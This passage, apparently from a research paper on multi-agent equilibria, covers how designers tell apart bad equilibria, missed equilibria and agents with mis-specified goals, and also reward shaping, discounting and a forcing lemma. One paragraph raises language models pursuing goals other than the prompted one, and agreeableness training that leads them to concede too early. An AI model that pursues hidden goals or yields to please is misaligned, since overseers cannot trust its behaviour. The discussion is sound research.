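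- **Different goals:** the agents want something other than what the model assumes. The designer has to correct the model before its predictions mean anything.

To diagnose a bad outcome, a designer can first take each agent in turn, hold the other agents' strategies fixed, and look for the agent's best response under its modelled goal. If no agent can gain by changing its strategy, the outcome is a bad equilibrium. If an agent can gain, the designer can tell it about the better strategy. If the agent then adopts that strategy, it had probably failed to find it. If it understands the strategy and still refuses, its goal is probably different from the modelled one.

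| Experiment | Can it detect a bad equilibrium? | Can it detect a missed equilibrium? | Can it detect different goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strategies | only with exact calculations | yes, if the search reliably finds a gain | yes, because the experimenters set the rewards |
| Bargaining over two goods | no | no | no |
| Auction | yes, if all bids are known | yes, if all bids are known | no |
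| Dining philosophers | no | in part, by giving advice | no |

In Commons Harvest, it is unclear whether the agents did poorly because they failed to reach an equilibrium or because they reached a bad one. The gains found add up to 0.206, so at face value at least one of the four agents could gain more than 0.05 by changing only its own strategy, and the strategies are not a 0.05-equilibrium. But the margin of error is about 0.56, and nobody has calculated whether an equilibrium exists in which all four agents reach their required probabilities.

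In the dining philosophers experiment by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, the agents stopped deadlocking when they were advised which fork to take first, so they could coordinate and were willing to once they knew how. This is a clearer sign that they had missed a good outcome, but we can't tell whether the original deadlocks were equilibria without testing individual deviations.

The way a designer writes the reward can give trained agents different goals from the modelled ones. Adalat and colleagues also trained agents with handcrafted rewards meant to express the same goals, and report that these produced a different set of equilibria in practice. In Commons Harvest, an agent with such a reward earns 1 if it collects an apple and is never zapped, and −1 if it is zapped before it has collected one. Suppose that an agent entering the field has a 30% chance of success and a 40% chance of being zapped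 before its first apple. Its expected reward is −0.1 for entering and 0 for staying away, so it stays away and starves. Under the original goal, it would enter, because a 30% chance of success is better than none.

Discounting can have a similar effect. In the pursuit and capture games, a reward loses 1% of its value with every step, so an agent may prefer a quick success to a more likely one. Over 100 steps, the discounted reward can be up to 0.63 lower than the probability of success.

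With language models, the designer can read the prompt but not the goal the model actually pursues. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them concede too early. Their experiments don't test this, and a concession made to please the other side looks the same as one made by mistake.

The forcing lemma, which lets a designer rule out bad equilibria in advance, also holds for approximate equilibria. If an agent can force its goal with probability v, it achieves that goal with probability at least v − ε in every ε-equilibrium. For example, if each of four agents can force its own goal with probability one, all four goals hold together with probability at least 0.8 in any 0.05-equilibrium.

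If the specification doesn't follow from goals that the agents can force, even a small tolerance can make the worst outcome an equilibrium. Suppose a server earns 1.00 if it always answers requests and 0.97 if it always ignores them. Of these two strategies, only answering every request is an exact equilibrium. With a tolerance of 0.05, ignoring every request is also an equilibrium, and all the server's clients starve.
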